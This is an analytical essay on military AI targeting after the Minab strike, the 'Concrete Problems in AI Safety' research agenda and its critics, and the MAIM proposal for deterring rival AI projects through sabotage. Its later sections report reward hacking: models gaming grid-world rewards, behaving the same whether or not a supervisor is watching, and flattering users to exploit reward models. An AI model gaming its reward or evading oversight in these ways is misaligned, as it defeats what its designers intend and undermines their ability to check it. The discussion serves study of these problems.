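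Even a good check misses some errors when the target list is long. By Baker's count, American forces struck 6,000 targets in the first three weeks. If one record in 100 wrongly described a civilian building as military, the list would include 60 such buildings, and a check that caught 90 per cent of them would miss six. To bring the expected number missed below one, the check would have to catch more than 98 per cent, or commanders would have to attack fewer than 1,000 targets. Central Command has announced only improvements to checking.

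### Maven's earlier record

Supporters of military AI often say it will protect civilians by making targeting more precise. Evidence from real operations is scarce, so *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November, is worth attention despite its limits.

It opens with a case from Syria in October 2019. While US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

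The software in Barisha correctly detected a vehicle. A human observer who had noticed the vehicle might have made the same recommendation, but nobody had noticed it, so the detection endangered three people whom the soldiers would otherwise have overlooked. Better detection protects civilians only if the people using it can also tell who has been detected.

The extent of Maven's use in Iraq and Syria remains classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. Shabibi therefore looks at Somalia. According to Manson, US special forces at Baledogle airbase began using Maven's models there in December 2017, and engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Because the starting date is known, analysts can compare civilian harm before and after Maven's introduction. Shabibi finds that harm increased afterward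 and that there is no evidence that the software reduced it.

The second half of that finding is the stronger one. An increase after December 2017 does not show that Maven caused it, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 the Trump administration had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. If an air force doubles its strikes and each one is as dangerous to civilians as before, deaths will double. Deaths could rise even if software made each strike safer, as long as the number of strikes grew enough to outweigh the improvement. To separate these effects, researchers would need the rate of harm per strike, a list of the strikes in which operators used Maven, and some adjustment for the change in rules. Until the military publishes the list, which it has, the study gives good reason to doubt that early military AI protected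 civilians but only weak reason to believe that it endangered them.

### Accident or crime

An engineer takes "preventable" to mean that something can be fixed, but to a lawyer it sounds like an admission of fault. Human Rights Watch explains that the customary law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The UN mission concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation" to do so.

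Public evidence supports this conclusion. Baker points out that the school appeared in Iranian business listings and on Google Maps. Spending ten minutes looking up each of the 6,000 targets would have taken 1,000 hours, or one week for 25 people. Some targets would have needed longer, and some are not on any public map, but the school was on one, and planners had years to look.

A failure to verify breaks the law of war but is not automatically a war crime. The mission also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike the same morning on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd. That strike killed at least 22 people, and Central Command denies carrying it out. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators thought US forces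 had acted recklessly.

The mission's finding that the Minab strike was indiscriminate fits awkwardly with its finding that the missiles hit exactly the building the Americans had aimed at. In the usual definition, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or method that cannot be confined to one. Someone who aims at a building in the false belief that it is military has mistaken what it is, which seems different from firing without caring what gets hit. The best defence of the first finding is that firing at a building without checking what it is shows the same indifference. That defence depends on recklessness, which international courts have not treated consistently. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the statute of the International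 Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

CNN's report about the bypassed warnings matters because commanders who saw a warning that the data were old and went ahead knowingly took a risk. If no warning reached them, the case for a crime is much weaker, although the duty to verify would still apply. The mission acknowledged that its evidence included no American answers. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticises the mission's reasoning, but also calls the war an act of aggression and says that the United States, Israel and Iran have undoubtedly all committed war crimes in it. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues more generally that this law cannot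 give the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians.

In *War Torts* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Crootof identifies a deeper problem. Prosecutors can charge individuals who deliberately attack civilians or commit other serious violations, and a state must make reparations for its unlawful acts. But nobody is legally accountable for harm that was both lawful and unintended, however many people die. An army that takes every feasible precaution and still destroys a school owes the families no compensation. Crootof sees the responsibility gap that philosophers find in autonomous weapons as part of this older gap, which AI may widen by causing more accidents. She proposes that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the act was lawful.

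On the evidence so far, Minab is not a clear case of Crootof's gap, because the United States probably broke the duty to verify and so owes reparations. In practice this helps the families little, because they have no obvious court in which to claim and the United States has not admitted firing the missiles. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called for full compensation. Under Crootof's scheme, the families would need to prove only who caused the deaths, without having to prove recklessness from documents the Pentagon controls.

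Critics can fairly object that a rich state might treat such payments as a price for killing civilians, and that the states most likely to owe money have the least reason to sign. The families also would not learn from a payment who made the decision.

In the engineers' sense, the strike was clearly an accident. It could also be a crime, because people can cause accidents recklessly. Safety engineering and law conflict over what to do with the evidence, because every easy precaution that a safety review identifies also helps to prove that verification was feasible. A government worried about legal liability therefore has a reason to keep a good safety review secret, and if it does, neither engineers outside the military nor the courts can use it.

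### Whose decisions?

Baker thinks much of the public argument was about the wrong machine. Within days of the strike, members of Congress were asking how much AI the Pentagon had used, and The New Yorker asked whether Claude could be trusted to obey orders in combat. Baker borrows from the STS scholar Morgan Ames, who calls a technology charismatic when it draws attention, money and credit away from everything around it. Critics can fall for a charismatic technology as easily as salespeople can. While people argued about whether a chatbot had hallucinated, they paid less attention to who had designed the targeting process and who had authorised the war.

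Baker's main argument in the essay is that friction, which military reformers see as waste, also gives people occasion to exercise judgement. Friction is the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the errors, contradictions and delays that keep any operation from going as planned. Someone who has to reconcile two conflicting reports, or defend a target in a meeting, has a chance to notice that the target is wrong. Organisations depend on this judgement but dislike admitting it, because they want to appear to follow rules. Reformers who remove the meetings may therefore not realise that they have removed the judgement too.

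Baker traces the effort to remove friction back through several wars. In the late 1960s the United States scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the route by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The North Vietnamese played recordings of truck engines, herded animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to fool the chemical detectors. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks, but the CIA found that one year's claims exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in North Vietnam. As with the Patriot's "probable kills" in 1991, the people running the system had relied on its own count of its successes.

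The best evidence that friction can save lives comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied the allied air operations centre, where American and British officers took turns in charge. The British worked under tighter rules and reconsidered risks before approving attacks, which Fyfe called "a very positive dampening effect". Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares only a few shifts in one war. The tighter rules may also have kept the British from approving the most dangerous attacks, in which case the rules made the difference rather than the slower pace.

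Speed explains less about Minab than Baker suggests. Baker writes that nobody was going to search for the school at 1,000 decisions an hour, but that figure was a goal for exercises. The campaign averaged about 12 targets an hour, or 6,000 in three weeks, though the first morning was far busier, with hundreds of strikes. The building had been on a list for years, and nobody had looked it up in peacetime either. A slower process on 28 February would have helped only if someone had been assigned to question the list.

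Baker's point about responsibility holds up better. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders make the decision to strike, which directs attention to whoever approved the strike. Baker also insists that people are responsible, but means those who decided that deliberation was delay, bought a system to shorten it and started the war. Baker argues that calling Minab an AI problem gives these people "a place to hide". Arguably, saying that a human was in charge does the same if it refers only to the officer in front of the screen.

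That officer's responsibility depends on what the screen showed. A platform that merges eight or nine sources into one package can hide the fact that the main source is 13 years old. In that case the software shaped the decision without making it, and "humans, not AI" would be a misleading summary. CNN's account suggests otherwise, because commanders could have bypassed a warning only if they had received one. Publishing the target package and a record of who saw which warnings would largely settle the matter, and would show whether the review's phrase about overreliance on Maven refers to careless officers or a badly designed display.

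### Speed as a measure of success

On 26 November 2026, Newsweek published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, which accuses American leaders of mistaking speed and scale for victory. This strategic criticism would hold even if all 6,000 targets had been genuine military sites, because a count of targets measures effort rather than whether the war achieved its political aim.

The preference for speed comes partly from a strategy the Pentagon announced in 2014 for keeping ahead of China and Russia, which had acquired precision weapons of their own. Robert Work, its leading advocate, wanted American forces to make decisions faster than either rival could. This makes sense against an equal opponent with mobile missiles, since whoever finds the other's launchers first may win. But attacking thousands of sites in a weaker country will not necessarily make its government give in. During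 the Kosovo war, General Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets, and according to Lindsay the demand made it easy to justify almost any target as linked to the Yugoslav government. B.'s superiors in Gaza created the same pressure by shouting for more names.

Events since February give the charge some support. On 4 December, more than nine months after the first strikes, American fighters near the Strait of Hormuz were still defending ships against Iranian missiles and drones. But a long war does not prove that speed was the mistake. Iran might have done more damage if the United States had begun slowly, and nobody can test that. Newsweek's headline also blurs the charge. Leaders who treat a high target count as success have misled themselves, and saying that AI betrayed them is the kind of displacement that Baker describes.

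The strategic reading suggests a different remedy from Central Command's. If most of the 6,000 strikes did little for the war's aims, commanders could have spared civilians by leaving out low-value targets, even without better checking. Better checking may even lead to more strikes, because commanders can more easily add targets to a list that looks reliable. On the revisionist view in just war ethics, if the war was an act of aggression, as Opinio Juris maintains, even a perfectly verified attack on the naval base next to the school was wrong.

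Commanders can reply that they must decide fast in the opening hours of a war, because surprise is lost within minutes and a surviving launcher may kill people on their own side. This argument is serious when the target is a launcher that can drive away, but the school had stood in the same place for years, and an analyst could have checked it at any time before the war began.

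## The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and its critics

Investigators of the Minab strike looked for causes in an old database, staff cuts and a chain of command. Researchers in AI safety more often look inside the machine-learning system itself, a habit that owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that may result from "poor design of real-world AI systems". Its six authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, divided the subject into five research problems that people still work on.

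### Five problems and a cleaning robot

At the time, public debate about AI accidents centred on imagined superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought this made the discussion needlessly speculative, and wanted problems that researchers could experiment on straight away. Many of their examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. Designers express what they want as an objective function, a formula that scores the results. The paper illustrates these problems with a hypothetical robot that cleans an office.

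| Problem | Where the trouble starts | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The robot can score well without doing the task | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want costs too much to do often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
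| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the one where it trained | Wash the office pets with soap |

The obvious fixes tend to fail. A designer might try to prevent side effects by penalising the robot for every change in the office since it started, but then the robot would have a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but suddenly standing still may do harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

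Amodei and colleagues found the same few causes of bad objectives in very different systems, so they rejected the view that a bad objective only shows one designer's carelessness. One of these causes is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Cleaning an office well may normally take a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. For a similar reason, Leveson doesn't stop at operator error when she explains failures. She looks for general causes in how people design and manage whole systems, whereas Amodei and colleagues looked for them in how programs learn.

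In all five problems, a designer wants something reasonable and the system fails by doing something else. Leveson and Thomas's definition is based on unplanned and unacceptable loss and does not mention designers. Both definitions cover Elaine Herzberg's death, since Uber did not intend its car to hit her. They differ on Minab, where every program may have behaved as its designers intended. The 2016 definition also leaves out harm that designers foresaw and accepted, as well as structural risk, the danger from competition between companies or states even if each system works as intended.

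"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, misuse, transparency and policy as related topics that are outside its scope but deserve urgent work. It also warns that a good general method for avoiding side effects would not replace testing or careful thought about each product.

Later writers adopted the 2016 paper's list of five problems, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses it to introduce AI safety. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) still defines misalignment as a departure from what humans intend, although it warns against treating alignment as a complete solution. Some of this work predates the 2016 paper, and safe exploration in particular already had a large literature, but the paper gave scattered projects a shared list of problems and a shared idea of what counts as failure.

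### Trying the vocabulary on real incidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the 2016 paper's five problems to real cases and looked for what the problem labels missed about those cases. The workshop paper is dated 2024, but other researchers have cited it since at least 2022.

Critics of the paper chose two crashes to illustrate safe exploration: the Uber crash in Tempe and a 2016 crash in Florida that killed Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a truck crossing the highway while on Autopilot. Both companies were gathering data on public roads from cars that were bound to make mistakes. AI researchers had already studied two relevant safeguards, supervision of the system and a way for a person to interrupt it safely, but their vocabulary describes only whether a safeguard exists. These crashes depended on whether people used the safeguards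 they had. Uber's managers could watch footage of their operators but rarely did, and Brown could have braked at any time but had come to rely on the automation.

They mistakenly write that the NTSB declared Uber's inadequate safety culture the official cause of the Tempe crash. The board listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors, which supports their argument less than they suggest, although the board's recommendations to organisations do support it.

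Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix gave contestants records of what its subscribers had watched, other researchers showed how to identify people in the anonymized data, and subscribers sued. The harm came from the company's decision to release data, before any program had acted on anyone. Raji and Dobbe add that a company may knowingly profit from harm to people with less power, so its intentions are a poor standard of safety. This is a good objection to the 2016 definition, but the Netflix case is a weaker test of the vocabulary because Amodei and colleagues had set privacy aside as a separate topic.

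Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer centre in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson, a system meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they trained Watson on medical guidelines and journal articles. This fits the 2016 paper's description of the problem well, because the developers used an easily obtained substitute for something they could not check directly. Raji and Dobbe also ask whether machine learning suited the job at all. They point out that IBM had more success in genomics, where the data are structured and consistent.

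Raji and Dobbe also describe a new cancer drug that regulators approved based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. They present this as a reason the project closed. That cannot be right, because they date the drug to 2018 but cite a 2017 article for the closure.

In the Uber, Tesla and Watson cases, the label described a real technical difficulty but not the decision most worth changing: how Uber supervised its operators, how Tesla kept drivers attentive, and whether a hospital should have bought Watson. The four cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often accidents fall outside the paper's vocabulary.

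### What a safety engineer would study instead

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. Some, such as the warning about blame, mainly concern how to run an organisation, but three would change what a researcher studies.

One of Dobbe's arguments is that reliable parts do not make a system safe, so researchers should look for hazards in the whole system. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will occur. Such a model may make policing less fair even after researchers adjust it to pass a fairness test. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a year, but police patrol one more heavily and catch 20 offenders there, compared with 10 in the other. A model trained on those arrests will rate the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. A researcher who studied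 only the model would miss how the patrols skewed its data.

Another lesson is to explain accidents by missing constraints, as STAMP does, rather than by a chain of events. Tesla's first statement on Brown's death described a chain of events in which neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed a white trailer against a bright sky, so neither braked. An engineer looking for missing constraints would say that a car must not steer itself where traffic can cross its path unless it can detect that traffic, and must not let its driver disengage for long. Researchers then study both how to recognise white trailers and who could have enforced these constraints, such as Tesla's designers or a regulator.

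Dobbe also takes from Leveson the claim that systems tend to drift towards higher risk. Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of safety research, found that defences decay when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs. This drift happens among the people around a model, so it differs from distributional shift, which refers to changes in what the model encounters. When Uber removed the second operator from its cars, they became more dangerous regardless of whether the software changed. No earlier test of the software would have caught this. To detect drift, researchers have to follow a system in use, through audits, accident investigations and staff reports of problems.

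The two vocabularies overlap more than their users tend to admit. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Some families lost their homes. Dobbe argues that nobody had modelled what a false accusation does to a family. Amodei and colleagues could call this a negative side effect, because the objective left the families out. An alignment researcher would respond by adding the missing harm to the objective, while Dobbe wants families to have a proper way to contest the decision, which can help even when nobody foresaw the particular harm.

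Dobbe warns that it is naive to expect these strategies to transfer easily. AI systems are so flexible that their designers struggle to list the constraints, and any model of a system gives power to whoever creates it.

### Six lessons from older disasters

In July 2026, Kroll, Smart and colleagues extended the criticism in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which lists lessons they think the AI industry has not learned. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book that challenged car makers' habit of blaming drivers for crashes. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a program tells two classes apart.

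| Unlearned lesson | An earlier case | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | NASA lost sight of the safe temperature range for the Challenger shuttle | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward launches, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Soviet leaders hurried the building of reactors before Chernobyl | Companies talk of an "AI race" and ship test versions as infrastructure |
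| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying stress test | Companies send findings about harm through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | A badly formatted security update stopped computers worldwide | Developers leave safety to filters and guard models |
| Passing responsibility down | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France 447 | Companies keep a "human in the loop" who takes the liability |

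Kroll and colleagues classify alignment as an improvement to a component. It can be worth having, but a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still be used in a hospital where nobody has time to check its advice.

One case Kroll and colleagues discuss is a program that selected patients for extra medical care, using the past cost of their care to estimate how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The case could have appeared in the 2016 paper as an example of a measure that stopped tracking what the designers wanted. But the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, so Kroll and colleagues classify it as poor risk perception. Replacing cost with a better measure would help these patients, and finding out why the developers missed the problem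 despite their concern might help the next team avoid a similar mistake.

The catalogue has the same weakness as Ding's choice of cases, because many organisations rush and hide bad news without causing a disaster. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, because they think these distract from harm in real systems. This seems inconsistent with their admiration for Leveson, whose method lets engineers start looking for hazards before the machine exists.

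### Can the criticism become a method?

The usual reply to such criticism is that it gives engineers nothing to do, because a call for justice or inclusion doesn't specify which part of a model to change. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the scoping argument. The 2016 paper pairs its problems with experiments. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed giving a program its reward in only a random 10 per cent of episodes, to see whether it could still learn nearly as fast. Anyone with a computer can try this and compare two solutions. The effect of a strong safety department can't be tested this way, because nobody can run the same company both with and without one.

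*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* adds that developers cannot rely only on general methods for software safety. Kroll and colleagues share some of this doubt. They ask whether STAMP will work on systems whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules, and whether it would oversimplify the social harms that critics care about.

Attempts to make the criticism measurable can lose much of its content. The survey *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 32 papers that define alignment in terms of safety constraints. The social part of this work typically consists of sets of harmful prompts, target refusals and scoring rules, which researchers often take from older datasets without asking whether they suit another population. *The Missing Variable* (2025) instead adds a term for sociotechnical alignment to the traditional risk formula. An analyst can then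 calculate a result, but still has to decide how to score a company whose staff are afraid to report problems.

Site reliability engineering, a practice that large internet companies already use, answers the scoping argument better because it governs an organisation with a rule as exact as any benchmark. Managers agree in advance on a service's error budget, which is the amount of downtime it may have. If the target is 99.9 per cent availability, the budget is about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once outages have used it up, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but the process discourages this and requires a written review.

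It works partly because outages are easy to count and cost the company money. The software supplier's monitoring does not detect when a family is wrongly accused of fraud. The scoping argument is therefore strongest where nobody records the harm, and better reporting could weaken it.

Some AI developers already use safety cases, another method borrowed from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the safety cases used for frontier AI. It recommends that developers draw on established safety practice and cover a system from development to use after release.

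### A divide measured by keywords

Critics and technical researchers could combine their methods more easily if they worked together. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how often they do. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In the network of co-authors, 83.1 per cent of the links were within either the safety community or the ethics community. They report that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities.

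For that second claim, Roytburg and Miller's detailed results concern authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people in the network having a great many co-authors, and it is weak evidence about safety and ethics.

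The 83.1 per cent figure has a different problem. Roytburg and Miller labelled papers by their keywords, and authors by their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51 per cent counted as mixed. Authors labelled purely safety or purely ethics have written only papers of that kind, so any co-authorship link between the two fields must involve a mixed author. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are exactly consistent with there being only two groups, so the calculation seems to have assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics.

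The labels also produce some clustering because two people who write all their papers together always get the same label, whatever their other interests. Comparing the result with shuffled labels does not solve this, because shuffling breaks the link between co-authors' labels and their shared papers. A fairer test, for each pair of co-authors, would label each person using only papers written without the other.

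Safety and ethics researchers appear to be only partly separated in the network. Within five steps, 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers were connected, compared with 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. On this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

The choice of keywords matters too. Roytburg and Miller took the safety terms from surveys that consider the five problems of 2016, so those problems helped to define the field they measured. "Sociotechnical perspective" counts towards ethics, which could place a safety engineer among the ethics researchers. Although "AI arms race" counts towards safety, neither keyword list covers deterrence, hazard analysis or accident investigation. The study did not measure strategic studies or safety engineering, so it cannot show how far either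 is from AI safety.

Research topics show a different pattern from co-authorship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that safety and ethics research had grown more alike, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. Researchers in both fields now study unreliable benchmarks, models that nobody can interpret, and weak governance. Some of this convergence may be superficial, since AI writing tools could be making all papers sound alike.

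### What researchers study in 2026

Of the five problems, reward hacking now has the most obvious influence on research. It has its own surveys, such as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), and has become closely linked to scalable oversight. People cannot judge every answer a chatbot gives, so developers train a second model to predict human judgements and reward the chatbot accordingly. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training models to predict rewards in this way. The chatbot can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes, for example by flattering users.

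*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in small grid worlds that researchers built in 2017 to study problems like those on the 2016 list. In one, a boat is supposed to circle a track and earns points on arrow tiles along the way, but GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off the same tile. In another, the shortest route crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took that route whether or not the supervisor was there, and scored 28 on the visible reward but 13 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores.

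These results need care because the prompts did not tell the models what the task was. A model that has to guess its designer's intention may miss it without gaming anything. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of roughly 45, but another model reached 48 with no instructions. Good scores can also mislead. One model did very well on a test of whether it would resist being shut down, but only because it mistook the shutdown square for an object to collect.

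Distributional shift is still difficult. In the world that tests it, where the layout changes, the best of the four models averaged −6.5 when about 40 was possible. All four nearly solved the world that tests safe exploration, so that problem needs harder tests. Newer models may do better on all of these.

Much less research covers what happens after release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. Company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, had declined. Part of the reason is that outside researchers cannot see how people use a company's products.

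Organisational questions are harder still to study from outside. Kroll and colleagues found little research on whether documenting datasets and models makes anyone safer, although there are many competing standards for doing so. Researchers also know little about whether warnings inside AI companies reach the people who approve a release, or how readily staff come to accept warning signs because nothing has gone wrong yet. One useful study would compare how many serious incidents followed when safety reviewers could block a product's release and when they could only advise. Companies would have to disclose both the reviewers' powers and the incidents.

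## The 2025 proposal to deter rivals by threatening their AI projects

Safety reviewers who can block a release still work for a company that fears its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) brought this kind of pressure into AI risk research. At the time, most analysts divided risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and therefore on a careless engineer or a malicious user. They added structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation so that even competent, well-meaning people come under pressure to make dangerous choices.

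Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies relied on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Suppose two countries each need 14 days to mobilise, and one begins as a precaution. If the other waits four days to give diplomacy a chance, its army will be four days behind. The second country therefore mobilises at once, and the first concludes that it was right to start. The countries may end up at war even though the trains run on time and every official follows a sensible plan. Historians dispute how much the railways contributed in 1914.

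To recognise a structural risk, an analyst can ask whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the avalanche off. Competition can also influence how a machine is designed. They cite the Uber crash in Tempe, and say engineers had turned off emergency braking because a jerky car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The NTSB later reported technical reasons for that decision, so commercial pressure may explain less of it than Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought.

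Within a country, a regulator can relieve such pressure by holding every company to the same rules. States have no authority above them, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended that governments develop shared norms and institutions, with help from historians and social scientists. Six years later, another group proposed that states deter their rivals by threatening their AI projects.

### A malfunction as a safeguard

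In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its best-known idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

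The argument starts from a fear of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone possessed it might invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even make their nuclear forces useless. Those rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals. Either risk would give other states reason to stop the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

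Rivals also have the means to interfere. The most advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and most companies guard their secrets poorly. A worried state could start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. If every government expects its rivals to escalate in this way, none should try to dominate the others.

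To keep this arrangement stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* says governments should tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection for rivals to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

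MAIM reverses the usual meaning of failure. NORAD and Uber wanted to prevent malfunctions, but under MAIM a state deliberately causes one because it fears that its rival's AI will work. A company that protects its computers from intruders is normally being responsible, but under MAIM a rival government might see that protection as preparation for a bid to dominate.

### Knowing when to attack

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state must also be able and willing to carry out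 its threat. The threatened harm must exceed the likely gain, and the other side must respond to such incentives.

Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's main weakness. AI may take over research gradually, so there might be no particular day when a project goes from acceptable to forbidden. A company that builds a better programming model also builds a better AI researcher, whether or not it means to. If rivals wait until the research is fully automated, they may have little time to react.

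Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But automated research in a guarded building is much harder to notice than a blackout, which a government can recognize as serious without a precise definition.

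In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of how close a country is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior US officials said it surprised them. A spy agency could miss a similar advance, or it could see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly report a race to superintelligence. Closer spying might help, but the rival could not easily tell whether the spies had come to monitor its work or to steal it.

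The stakes that MAIM assumes make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a government believes that domination by a rival would be 20 times as bad as the conflict an attack would cause, and that the attack would certainly work. It should attack whenever it thinks the chance that the rival is about to succeed is above 5 per cent (1 ÷ 20). If it attacks at that threshold and its estimates are accurate, 19 of every 20 attacks will hit a project that was not about to succeed. These numbers are invented, but any government that takes the threat of domination this seriously will be tempted to act on weak evidence.

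Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because without inspections a state cannot detect the activity it is threatening to punish, so its threat is not credible. The state could threaten unrelated targets to force its rival to accept inspections, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

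### Would the threat work?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a threatened state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it may carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

A state may reasonably hope that its AI project would survive sabotage. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis reports that sabotage was common in exercises where players acted as the US and Chinese governments. It slowed both sides, but he had not seen it stop either one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that slowing a rival is still useful, because the rival must spend money on defence and may choose safer research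 methods if those are less likely to provoke an attack.

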